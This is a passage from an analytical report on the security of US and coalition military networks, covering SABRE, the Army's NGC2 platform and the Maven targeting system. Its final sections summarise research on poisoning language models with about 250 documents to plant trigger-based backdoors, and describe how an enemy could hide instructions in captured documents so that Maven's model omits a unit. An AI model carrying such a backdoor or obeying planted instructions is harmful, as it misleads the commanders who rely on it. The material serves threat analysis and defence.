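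Another DISA official, Jason Martin, told the June conference that friendly fire had shot down three American F-15s over Kuwait on 1 March 2026. "We have to assume there was a communication problem," he said. The investigation was still open, and Martin offered no evidence that separate networks were to blame.

Stanton also argues that consolidation improves security, because a common baseline reduces "an immense and varied attack surface" to one environment that his defenders understand well. Fewer kinds of equipment should mean fewer forgotten entry points, but a flaw in the common environment could expose every member at once, as with the F-35's shared servers.

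### From guarded networks to guarded data

Traditional security protects a network's boundary with firewalls and logins, but anyone inside can often reach a great deal, as DOT&E's red teams found.

A gateway, which the Pentagon calls a cross-domain solution, connects networks with different levels of secrecy or different members. A person or a program checks each item and passes on what the rules allow. For example, a gateway might let through a target's coordinates but remove the details of the sensor that found it. A flaw in the gateway can undo the separation between the networks.

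Data-centric security attaches the rules to each piece of data. A label, or tag, records how secret a report is and which countries may read it. Software then compares the label with the person asking:

access = verified identity AND approved device AND sufficient clearance AND nation on the release list

If a secret report is releasable to the United States, Australia and Japan, a Japanese officer with the right clearance and an approved laptop can open it, but a British officer with the same clearance on the same network cannot.

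Zero trust checks identity and device for every request. Stanton expects this to stop intruders from moving from one part of a network to another. Data-centric security, which DoD OIG describes as "allowing data to protect itself", depends on software that reads and enforces the labels on the data. That software and the identity records it uses become some of the most valuable targets in the coalition.

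### One target report, two routes

Suppose a partner's drone photographs a missile launcher and an American commander has to decide whether to strike it. This table simplifies each route. Real networks will mix the two routes for years.

| Stage | Separate networks | Shared network with labelled data | Main entry points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The drone sends its image to the partner's network | The same | Scene, camera, image-recognition model, radio link |
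| Report | A partner analyst writes a description | The analyst or a program also adds labels | Analyst's account; labelling program in the new design |
| Release | An officer or gateway approves the report for the US-partner network | Software compares the label with the coalition's rules | Gateway in the old design; release rules in the new |
| Transfer | An American operator copies the report to a US network | Approved users can find the report directly | Operator's account and copied files; shared servers in the new design |
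| Decision | The commander reads it on a US screen | The commander sees it beside other partners' reports | Commander's account; shared identity service in the new design |

The new route removes the retyping and some of the waiting, but a decoy launcher can still fool the camera, and the false detection then reaches more people sooner. The old route's delays give an analyst more chances to notice a mistake, though a tired operator who retypes reports all night will also introduce errors.

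If an attacker adds a country to the release list in a report's label, the network will give that country the report. If the attacker removes the United States from the list, the commander never sees the report of the launcher, and the software raises no alarm because it is enforcing the label correctly. A false note about a report's origin could also make a model's unchecked prediction look like an analyst's confirmed sighting.

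Accidental labeling errors have the same effects. If a coalition labels 100,000 items a day and gets one in 10,000 wrong, ten items a day will go to the wrong readers or fail to reach the right ones.

An attacker who steals a user's identity can do whatever that user is allowed to do. With the analyst's account, the attacker could report a launcher that doesn't exist. With the commander's account, the attacker could read reports from every partner whose data the commander is allowed to see, which under the old design would take a separate login for each network. Zero-trust checks may detect the attacker if the device is unfamiliar, but a stolen identity is much harder to spot when it is used from the owner's infected laptop. An administrator's account is the most dangerous, because an attacker could use it to change the release rules or create new users for the whole coalition.

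### The Inspector General's findings on SABRE

The Air Force planned the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE) as its network for sharing data with coalition partners. It offers chat, email, file sharing, voice and video. SAIC, the main contractor, claims in *Coalition Data Sharing at Never-Before-Achieved Scope and Scale* that SABRE can set up a new group of partners in minutes to hours instead of months, but the page gives no test results.

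DoD OIG evaluated the effort between July 2024 and May 2025. The evaluators found progress, but also gaps that led to three recommendations.

| Gap | Recommendation | Status in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No clear standard for SABRE's first usable release | The Air Force should define one | Open; the Air Force agreed and expected to finish in August 2025 |
| No standard, repeatable way to assess the risk of data-centric networks | The Pentagon's chief information officer should create one | Closed; a Pentagon committee approved a framework in March 2025 |
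| No common standard for labels | The chief information officer should set one with the Pentagon's AI office | Open; the chief information officer agreed |

Evaluators watched SABRE in a 2024 exercise but could not determine how well it would support CJADC2, because nobody had defined what the finished network had to do. Programme staff replied that software under continuous development was unlikely to have a clear finishing point. That is a fair objection to a final deadline, but the network still needs a minimum standard before partners put secrets on it.

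The second gap left commanders to approve networks by their own criteria. A Joint Staff official told the evaluators that the Pentagon's existing process could not effectively assess a data-centric network. The stakes are higher than for an ordinary system because, when the Pentagon's central risk committee accepts a risk on everyone's behalf, the organisation receiving the system is not allowed to refuse to deploy it.

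That committee approved the new framework on the condition that it review the process after six months, including an intelligence assessment of the threat. The Inspector General closed the recommendation before that review was due. The closure therefore shows that the Pentagon had a method, but not whether SABRE would pass.

The missing label standard may be the most serious gap, because the design depends on labels. If one country's software reads "coalition" as five nations and another's reads it as ten, a report can leak even when both systems work correctly. The Pentagon was aligning its labels with an allied publication on data-centric sharing.

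The evaluators also found a legal problem. In their summary, they warned that the plan "may not comply" with policy on sharing information with foreign partners, but in the detailed finding they wrote that the approach "is not compliant". The Pentagon redacted the surrounding passages, so outsiders can't tell which rules were at issue or how large the conflict was. The evaluators believed the technology had developed faster than the policy.

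The published findings deal with identities, labels and approvals, which AI will depend on once it starts to use coalition data. None of the findings concerns an attack on a learned model.

### Progress since the evaluation

In August 2025, Defense One (2025) quoted DISA's John Hale as saying that the Pentagon had "kind of missed the ball" on secret-level cloud services for coalition partners. DISA has since taken responsibility for partner networks and is building the Coalition Information Environment, the infrastructure those networks will run on. In his March 2026 testimony, Stanton promised a first working version by January 2027 but did not mention SABRE, so it is unclear how much of the Air Force's design survives.

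DefenseScoop's *DISA testing Mission Partner Environment capabilities in Indo-Pacific* (2026) describes plans to demonstrate the capabilities at an autumn exercise called Olympus Fires, then expand them in the Pacific and later in Europe. DISA started with the data needed for artillery and missile strikes. Smith (2026), in *DISA to Develop Coalition Data-Sharing Capability Under New MPE Strategy*, reports that the network will have three layers so that a mission can continue if part of the network fails. A global security centre will work with regional ones to defend it. Courter acknowledged that DISA did not yet fully know what the mature arrangement would look like.

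The Army has moved faster on a smaller scale. SIGNAL Media's *U.S. Army’s Indo-Pacific Tactical MPE Ready To Fight Tonight* reports that its I Corps' partner network had reached an unofficial initial capability. *GDIT puts Vion mission partner environment technology through its paces* (Harper, 2026) reports that the contractor GDIT tried portable cloud equipment with zero trust software in a Pacific exercise. Recent exercises suggest the Army and its partners are getting closer to a single-screen system, according to *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026).

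These reports are evidence that the connections are improving, but not that they can resist attack. DoD OIG's *Audit of Cybersecurity Controls over the U.S Indo-Pacific Command Mission Partner Environment* (2024) announced an audit that addresses resistance to attack more directly, by examining who can access information on the Pacific partner network. The audit was still under way in July 2025.

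Zero trust will also reach some systems later than others. *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), a set of Pentagon slides, sets a goal of basic zero trust on unclassified and secret information systems by the end of fiscal 2027. The provisional date for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, is fiscal 2030, and guidance for weapons was still pending in December 2025. So for some years, a network that checks every user may receive target reports from sensors and weapons that do not. DOT&E plans to help coordinate tests of whole "kill chains", the sequences from sensor to weapon. These tests could expose weak points that a test of the network alone would miss.

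### NATO's standards and North American air defence

Under NATO's approach, called Federated Mission Networking, each country keeps its own network and builds it to common specifications. The approach grew out of the network that NATO forces shared in Afghanistan. AFCEA reports that 43 nations or affiliates take part in the group that manages it. NATO issues the specifications in rounds called spirals, and aligning with them is one of CJADC2's objectives.

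Common standards let a country join without buying American equipment or giving up control of its data. But they can also make each country depend on its partners' security. If the partners recognise each other's credentials, the Canadian network may admit a Polish officer because the Polish identity system has verified that person. An attacker who could issue false Polish credentials might then enter other countries' networks as a seemingly legitimate user. A standard can specify a credential's format, but each nation still has to protect the computer that issues its credentials.

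The demands on shared data will grow as alliances buy common AI tools, as NATO did in 2025 with a version of the Maven targeting system. Cloud Based Command and Control (CBC2), an air-defence system that the US Air Force first deployed in 2023, already combines shared data and AI. It supports NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches North American airspace. According to the Air Force, CBC2 brings many radar and other data feeds into one display and uses AI to help suggest courses of action.

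CBC2 should make aircraft easier to follow across the border, because controllers don't have to piece together separate pictures. It could also spread a false track from one compromised feed to controllers in both countries. Other radars covering the same area may expose the error, but a remote stretch of coast may have only one. People still choose the response, so the danger from the AI depends partly on whether they check the data behind its suggestions.

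SABRE can take in data from CBC2, according to SAIC's page. Such a link would let more partners benefit from the air picture, but it would also give an intruder in a partner's network a possible path to it. How far the intruder could get would depend on whether the link carried data one way or both ways.

### What one breached member revealed

Hackers had access to the Army National Guard network of one US state from March to December 2024. In a June 2025 memo, which NBC News reported the following month, the US Department of Homeland Security attributed the intrusion to Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to the Chinese government. The Chinese embassy replied that the United States had not produced conclusive evidence of the link. The National Guard confirmed the breach and said the intrusion had not prevented any missions.

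The hackers copied the network's configuration and its data traffic with the Guard in every other state and at least four territories. They also took administrators' login details, network diagrams and personal information about service members. The memo warns that the stolen material could help the hackers attack those other Guard organisations, but it does not describe break-ins at all of them.

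One compromised member can expose many others. If 54 organisations all exchange data with one another, they form 1,431 pairs (54 × 53 ÷ 2). An intruder in one organisation can watch only 53 of those pairs, or 3.7%, but those pairs include every other organisation.

According to the memo, the same group also took configuration files belonging to other government bodies earlier in 2024, and used at least one of them to help compromise a device at another agency. A configuration file can show which machines connect to each other and which software they run, so a later attacker has less searching to do.

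The hackers attacked ordinary network equipment, and the memo contains no evidence that they targeted an AI model. The state Guards also belong to one country and have much more in common than the members of a coalition do. Data-centric security could have kept the contents of the copied traffic secret if the Guard had encrypted each item and stored the keys elsewhere. It would not have hidden the network diagrams, and the stolen administrator logins might have let the hackers reach the keys.

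## The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control

The US Army is trying to combine the products of several dozen companies in a new platform, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with applications that draw on the same data. An officer planning an artillery strike once had to compare a target on one screen with friendly aircraft on another. With NGC2, the officer should be able to see both on a tablet.

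By August 2026 NGC2 had 45 applications, and more than 60 vendors were working on it, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). Most of what outsiders know about its security comes from a critical internal memo from September 2025 and later statements by Army officials.

### From radios to applications

GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit of the Army's plans for its battlefield networks, describes four layers, each with its own programme manager. The last column gives the Army's budget request for fiscal 2026, which totalled about $3.3 billion.

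| Layer | What it does | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves information between users by radio, satellite and other links | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Stores data and runs software, with or without a cloud connection | $1,211 million |
| Data | Gives all the applications a common source of information | $140 million |
| Application | Gives soldiers and commanders tools for tasks such as planning and tracking units | $215 million |

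Suppose a soldier marks an enemy vehicle on a tablet. A radio carries the report to a computer at a command post, where the data layer stores it in a form that other software can read. The planning and artillery applications can then both display the vehicle. The Army also wants AI tools to organise and analyse the combined data. Army officials call the data layer the heart of NGC2, though it accounted for only 4% of the request.

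The number of suppliers has grown quickly. The Army awarded the first contract for a whole division, worth $99.6 million over 11 months, to Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, to equip the 4th Infantry Division (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* (Minadeo, 2025) lists six partners, including Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir. In October 2026 the Army chose nine companies to build more applications for $93.6 million over a year (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026).

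### How one weak application can expose the rest

A shared data layer reduces the number of links that engineers have to build and protect. If 45 applications all exchanged data directly, they would need 990 links (45 × 44 ÷ 2). With a shared data layer they need 45, and defenders can monitor the traffic in one place. But each of those 45 links leads to the data that all the other applications use.

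A hypothetical application that forecasts fuel needs would need data on vehicle locations and remaining fuel. If the data layer gave it access to everything, an attacker who exploited a flaw in the application could also read the target list and the drone reports. If the application could write data too, the attacker could change the reported position of a friendly unit. The artillery application would then display the false position even though its own code had no flaw.

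Having more suppliers makes it more likely that at least one application is weak. If each of the 45 applications had an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 36% (1 − 0.99⁴⁵). Halving each application's risk would still leave a 20% chance of at least one.

Limiting what each application can access reduces what an intruder gains, though it doesn't change those percentages. If the fuel application could open only three of 45 equal-sized datasets, a breach of that application would expose 7% of the data instead of all of it. The engineers who rebuilt the Little Bird helicopter limited its programs in much the same way. In September 2025, the NGC2 prototype had no such limits on its users.

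### The September 2025 memo

Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo on 5 September 2025, seven weeks after the Army announced Anduril's contract. The trade news site Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Reuters saw it. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) quotes Chiulli's summary: "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". He added that the Army could not verify that the software was secure.

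| Problem | What Chiulli reported |
|---|---|
| Access | Any authorised user could open all applications and all data, regardless of clearance or duties |
| Activity logs | The platform kept no record of what users did |
| Outside applications | NGC2 hosted third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security |
| Flaws in one application | 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in the code |
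| Flaws in three more | Over 200 vulnerabilities each, all still awaiting assessment |

Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the platform as "very high risk" because of how likely an adversary was to gain "persistent undetectable access" to it.

The 600 or more vulnerabilities had not been assessed, so it was unclear how many an attacker could exploit. Scanning software often flags code that turns out to be harmless or that an attacker can't reach, and someone has to review the results. The 25 high-severity flaws may have mattered more than all the others.

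The combination was worse than any of the problems alone. An attacker who used a flaw in an application to take over one soldier's account would have had access to everything, and a disloyal soldier would have had the same access without needing a flaw. Without logs, investigators might never have found out what either of them had read.

In *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Pomerleau quotes Chiulli, who attributed these gaps to an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight". The problems that Reuters and Breaking Defense described were in ordinary software and its management. None involved an attack on a learned model, though an AI tool that used the shared data would have been exposed to any false data an intruder added.

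### What an authority to operate decides

Chiulli was the prototype's authorising official, the person who decides whether a system may run on a military network. The programme office describes the system and its security controls. Assessors test those controls, and engineers list the remaining flaws and how they plan to deal with them. The official then weighs the remaining risk against the need for the system and decides whether to grant an authority to operate, with or without conditions. Staff can run the process from day to day, but only the official can make that decision.

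An authority to operate therefore records that a named person knew about a system's risk and accepted it, not that the system has no flaws. The programme office can use a memo like Chiulli's to decide what to fix first, and commanders can use it to see what risk they would accept by using the system as it stood. The memo's "very high risk" rating was a judgement about what could happen, not a report of a break-in.

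This process suits equipment that seldom changes. Because NGC2 changes constantly, a full review of every update would leave soldiers waiting for fixes. Under a continuous authority to operate, the official approves the way a supplier builds, checks and monitors its software, and updates that follow those methods can go out without a new decision.

In October 2025 the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told Reuters that the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relies on could receive this kind of approval within a week. By April 2026 the Army had approved four platforms and was close to adopting the method Army-wide, according to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026).

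The faster process should shorten the long waits for security updates that GAO found in 2018, but it makes the automatic checks a target, as in the GCAP fighter programme.

### The companies' and the Army's replies

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir replied that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Garciga, Chiulli's supervisor, said he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities, and that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks.

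Palantir's reply could be true and still not answer the main criticism. Chiulli had counted flaws in third-party applications, and the lack of access limits affected the whole platform. Palantir's shares fell 7.5% on the day of the Reuters report, so the company also had a strong reason to reassure investors.

Garciga's account deserves more weight because the criticism had come from his own office. But *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes him as saying that his staff had helped to "put mitigations in place". A mitigation reduces a risk without necessarily removing the flaw. For example, an administrator can switch off a faulty application while its developer repairs it.

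The dates also suggest that some of the early work was containment. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* cites Army officials who said that an exercise called Ivy Sting went ahead without delay on 15 September, ten days after the memo. Engineers would have had to assess over 60 vulnerabilities a day to get through more than 600 by then. They could have assessed that many with good tools, but they are unlikely to have repaired them all.

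Access control was probably the slowest problem to solve. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that in October 2025 Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the senior staff officer for the Army's networks, was still asking, "How do we get attribute-based access control?" Coalition networks also need this kind of check on clearances and labels. Rey's question suggests that the Army had no finished solution to install, but he was talking about the Army's data in general, so it doesn't prove that every NGC2 user could still see everything.

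### How much to expect of a prototype

Defenders of the programme can argue that a seven-week-old prototype ought to fail a security review, and that the memo is therefore evidence that the Army's process worked. The review is meant to find flaws, which are easiest to fix before thousands of soldiers depend on the system. A team that perfected the security of every application before showing any to soldiers would also waste effort on tools the soldiers then rejected.

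That is a good defence of the 25 code flaws and the 600 unsorted ones, because a developer can usually repair a code flaw by changing one application, and waiting from September to November doesn't make the repair harder.

It is a weaker defence of the open access. To add access limits, engineers have to label the data, set permissions for each user and application, and make the software check them. All three jobs grow with the system. A platform that stored 100,000 unlabelled items a day would have 36.5 million to label after a year. Programs can label many of them automatically, but a mistake in the rules would then mislabel many items at once. An application built on the assumption that it can read all the data may also stop working when its access is limited.

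Missing logs are worse in that nobody can recreate them. If an intruder had entered the prototype in August 2025, logging that began in October would not show what the intruder had read.

The standard was not new either. DoD's *Zero Trust Overlays* (2024), which sets out controls for the Pentagon's zero trust design, already called for detailed access rules, divided networks and labels on data. Army officials now cite the drawbacks of adding security late to argue for their approach. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose 4th Infantry Division tested NGC2, said it "would take forever" to build the whole system and only then take it apart for security scans.

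Chiulli warned that users could misuse classified information, so the prototype's lack of access limits was already a danger in September 2025, as well as a future expense. It would have been acceptable if the prototype had held only invented data and a small group of testers had used it.

### Continuous scanning and a quarantined application

The Army now describes a much stricter system. Officials told Axios in 2026 that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the platform, and that security teams scan it again as they integrate it and while soldiers use it. Army Cyber Command has assessed NGC2's defences alongside the tests and passed its findings to the developers. Onebrief, a supplier, writes in *Foundation for Modern Mission Command* that there was "no shortcut" around scans, outside review and formal authorisation, though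 a company that has passed such a review has an interest in calling it strict.

These checks address Chiulli's complaint about unassessed applications. A code scan is good at finding known kinds of mistakes. But it does little against an attacker with a stolen login, whose commands look like the account owner's, and it can't show whether somebody poisoned an AI model's training data.

Monitoring can catch some of what a scan misses. Lt. Col. Ruben Rangel of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. If the tools worked as Rangel described, the Army had gained at least some of the visibility that Chiulli found missing a year earlier.

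Axios does not report what the investigators concluded. The quarantine may have stopped an attack from spreading through the shared data if the application was compromised, but if the application was only faulty or busy, soldiers lost the use of it unnecessarily.

False alarms would add up on a platform of this size. If each of 45 applications had a 1% chance of triggering one each day, a ten-day exercise would average 4.5 needless quarantines. An enemy who learned what triggers the monitor could set it off deliberately to disable the artillery application without taking it over. Commanders need a way to restore an important application quickly, but an easy override could lead them to ignore real alarms.

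### Passwords and lost connections

Soldiers using an earlier version of the tablet software had to enter long, complex passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Ellis told reporters that commanders pushed the vendors to change this. Soldiers now log in once, and further security checks run in the background.

The change probably improved security as well as convenience, since people who can't get through a login tend to share passwords or leave devices unlocked. But a tablet that stays logged in is more useful to an enemy who captures it. The background checks then have to detect that the wrong person is holding it, or an administrator has to cut off its access remotely, which works only while the tablet is connected.

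Connections were a weak point in the largest NGC2 test so far. *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about 10,000 people tried NGC2 and some 90 technologies over ten days in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, in California's Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), by a reporter who spent four days there, reports that soldiers valued the live location tracking and some of the AI-backed applications. It also describes equipment that lost its connection fairly often, applications that showed incomplete data, and hardware that overheated, including antennas that soldiers cooled with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

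Joseph Welch, the official in charge of buying the system, gave a more favourable account in August, saying that connectivity had remained strong despite constant interference. Both accounts may be accurate if the main network kept working while individual tablets lost their connection to it.

A lost connection also affects access control. A tablet that can't reach the network must either deny its user access or rely on stored permissions, which may still admit someone whose account an administrator has since closed. Some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use the tablets. An attacker can't alter a whiteboard over a network, but a whiteboard also won't show units' most recent movements.

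### Who has checked

Independent evidence is stronger for the practical problems than for the security improvements. Soldiers told a reporter about the overheating and the lost connections, and Ellis acknowledged the trouble with heat. The memo is also strong evidence, because Chiulli wrote it for colleagues rather than the public. The only evidence for the repairs after the memo, the continuous scanning and the quarantine comes from statements by Army officials and suppliers, who want the programme to succeed.

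GAO's audit is the main independent review so far. It focused on cost and schedule, but it also describes what the Army's test command reported after an Ivy Sting exercise in January and February 2026. The command saw good progress across all four layers but left a review of the system's vulnerabilities, and of how well it would survive new threats, to later events. The Army's own testers had therefore not finished that work five months after Chiulli's memo. The command also noted that the exercise had not tested the radios and other links at their limits.

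No public report describes a red team trying to move from one NGC2 application to the rest, which would be the most direct test of whether the access limits now work. The Army also has not published a test in which attackers tried to fool or poison the platform's AI tools.

The suppliers' influence gives outsiders another reason to want such a test. The Brennan Center for Justice's *The Business of Military AI* names Anduril and Palantir among the fastest-growing defence contractors and warns that industry leaders are gaining a larger role in testing and overseeing technology they profit from. This criticism is general and does not show that either company has hidden a flaw in NGC2.

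### One data layer for the whole Army

For most of the prototype phase, the Army had two competing versions, Anduril's in the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's in the 25th. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both. DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline* reports that Anduril's Lattice software will work with Palantir's Foundry, while Lockheed helps the 25th Infantry Division adopt them. Another company, Raft, supplies the registries that list the available data and services, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026).

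As with the F-35's shared software, the Army can now protect every division with one repair, but a flaw in Lattice could also expose every division. Anduril argues that "no single company should control every element" of the Army's command systems, and that a common layer lets the Army change applications without rebuilding what lies beneath them. The common layer itself will be harder to replace once every application depends on it.

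*Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the contract begins with $162.8 million to extend the data layer to I Corps, which commands four divisions in the Pacific. Units there may be thousands of miles apart and have to work with allies over unreliable links. Access limits will matter more in I Corps than in a single division, because the data may include secrets that one ally has shared with the United States but not with another. III Armored Corps in Texas began receiving the basic layers in September.

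The pace of NGC2's rollout depends on money that Congress had not approved by late October. *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army requested $904 million for research, development and scaling in fiscal 2027, while Axios and DefenseScoop give figures of about $4 billion. The larger figure may include radios and computers, since transport and infrastructure made up 89% of the previous year's request. Lawmakers had already shown some doubt. The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that a draft of the annual defence bill would hold back half of NGC2's development funds until the Army sent Congress a detailed report.

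The Army's tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps with NGC2 by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found that the Army had neither a schedule showing which units would receive NGC2 in each year after 2027 nor an estimate of the total cost, and the Pentagon agreed to produce both. Until the last unit changes over, the Army will have to run old and new command systems side by side. Any gateway between them will be another entry point for attackers, and the older system may lack the same logs and access limits that NGC2 lacked in 2025.

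## Commercial AI models in the Maven targeting system

Palantir, whose Foundry software supports NGC2's data layer, also built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for finding targets and planning strikes. The problems reported in NGC2 were in ordinary software. Maven also contains much ordinary software, but it relies on a commercial language model too, Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. In the same week in early 2026, the Pentagon went to war using Maven and declared Anthropic a security risk.

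### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, estimates that the system had about 80,000 users by 2026, up from 20,000 in May 2025. It describes roughly this sequence:

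1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar data, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box.
3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. Software ranks the aircraft and weapons that could strike the target, using time, distance and fuel.
5. An officer chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

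Staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000 people. The smaller team also has far fewer people who could notice that a target is wrong.

The language model mostly analyzes what the other parts of Maven have found. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, said that such models can take in thousands of detections, look for patterns over time and suggest what the enemy intends. Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform connects Maven to the model and provides several tools, including one that answers questions about uploaded documents and another that lets users build assistants that can call on other software.

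Palantir and Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to bring Claude to classified networks. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to work on such networks. CSIS reports that Claude powered all of Maven's language functions up to 2026. Amazon Web Services hosts the whole system, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

### The war with Iran

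The American and Israeli campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials as saying that Maven also helped choose the weapons.

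It is unclear how much of this Claude did. Image-recognition models can find a missile launcher without a language model. RUSI adds that the degree of human oversight in Iran is still unknown.

Oversight matters for security because a person is the last check on a false target. If two analysts each spent 30 minutes on every target, checking 1,000 targets in a day would take 1,000 hours of work, or 42 people on duty around the clock. A commander with fewer analysts would have to shorten the checks or strike fewer targets.

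A strike on a primary school in the city of Minab on the first day killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. RUSI calls the strike a human error, apparently caused by faulty historical data, though AI tools were almost certainly involved in preparing it. Neither RUSI nor Klare suggests that anyone tampered with the data. But if old data can pass every check before a strike, data altered by an enemy can too.

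### NATO's version

NATO's procurement agency finished buying the alliance's own version of Maven, MSS NATO, in March 2025. It serves Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. A shared system should save allies some retyping, but it can spread one country's false report to the planners of all 32 members.

NATO depends on American companies for this system, much as F-35 buyers depend on Lockheed Martin. If Palantir replaces the language model in the American version, NATO will have to test the replacement or maintain a configuration that differs from the American one. RUSI argues that Europeans should use the public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic to examine their own reliance on American suppliers in sensitive systems.

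### Entry points around the model

Maven runs on classified networks, which keep outsiders from simply logging in and querying the model. But models, software and documents still have to enter those networks. The possible attackers and defences in this table are inferences from Maven's design, not from reported attacks.

| Entry point | Who might use it | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Someone who publishes text that the vendor collects, or a contractor who writes examples | Filtering the data; further training |
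| Model file | An insider at the vendor or along the delivery route | Restricted access; checksums |
| Hosting | An insider or intruder with an administrator's account | Vetted staff; access limits and logs |
| Updates | Someone who can alter a new model before delivery | Tests of each new version |
| Documents the model reads | An enemy whose files or messages Maven collects | Treating their text as data, not as instructions |
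| Tools the model can call | Anyone who has already misled the model | Few permissions; human approval |

Model files, hosting and updates mostly need the same protection as other valuable software, but an attacker can use the training data and the documents without breaking into any computer. Neither CSIS nor RUSI describes a cyber-attack on Maven, though this is weak evidence of safety because the Pentagon would have good reason to keep a successful attack secret. The best public evidence on attacks through training data and documents comes from experiments on other systems.

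### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of a model's training data. An earlier experiment planted backdoors by corrupting 0.1% of it. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the later study. An attacker would struggle to insert that much text unnoticed.

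*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), by a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of a model's training data. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers inside a model). Most of the larger models trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

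They then gave each model 300 new pieces of text, with and without the trigger. They measured the change in perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 meant the output had visibly broken down.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share poisoned with 250 documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
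| 100 documents | No backdoor | No backdoor |
| 250 documents | Backdoor | Backdoor |

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. Souly and colleagues taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally, so an ordinary test would probably have missed the backdoor.

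A closed network doesn't protect against this kind of poisoning, because the model already contains the backdoor when it arrives. The network does make the backdoor harder to use, since the attacker has to get the trigger into something the model reads, such as a radio message that Maven intercepts, and can't see whether it worked. Gibberish output would alert the analyst, but it could still deny a commander the tool at a critical moment.

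The results don't show that 250 documents would compromise Claude. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test whether backdoors planted in early training would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The researchers also tested only simple behaviours. A backdoor that made a model overlook one kind of vehicle while it handled everything else correctly might take more examples, or might not work.

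Fine-tuning may be the more serious risk for the Pentagon, which has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers, since March 2025. If a vendor adapts such a model with a small specialised dataset, fewer people can access the data, but each of them has more influence over the result. Vetting those people helps reduce the risk, which it can't do for text collected from the public web.

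### Instructions hidden in documents

To use prompt injection against Maven, an enemy needs only to write something that the model will later read. A captured report could contain an instruction to leave a certain unit out of the model's summary. Maven's document tool is meant to read whatever users upload, so this entry point has to stay open.

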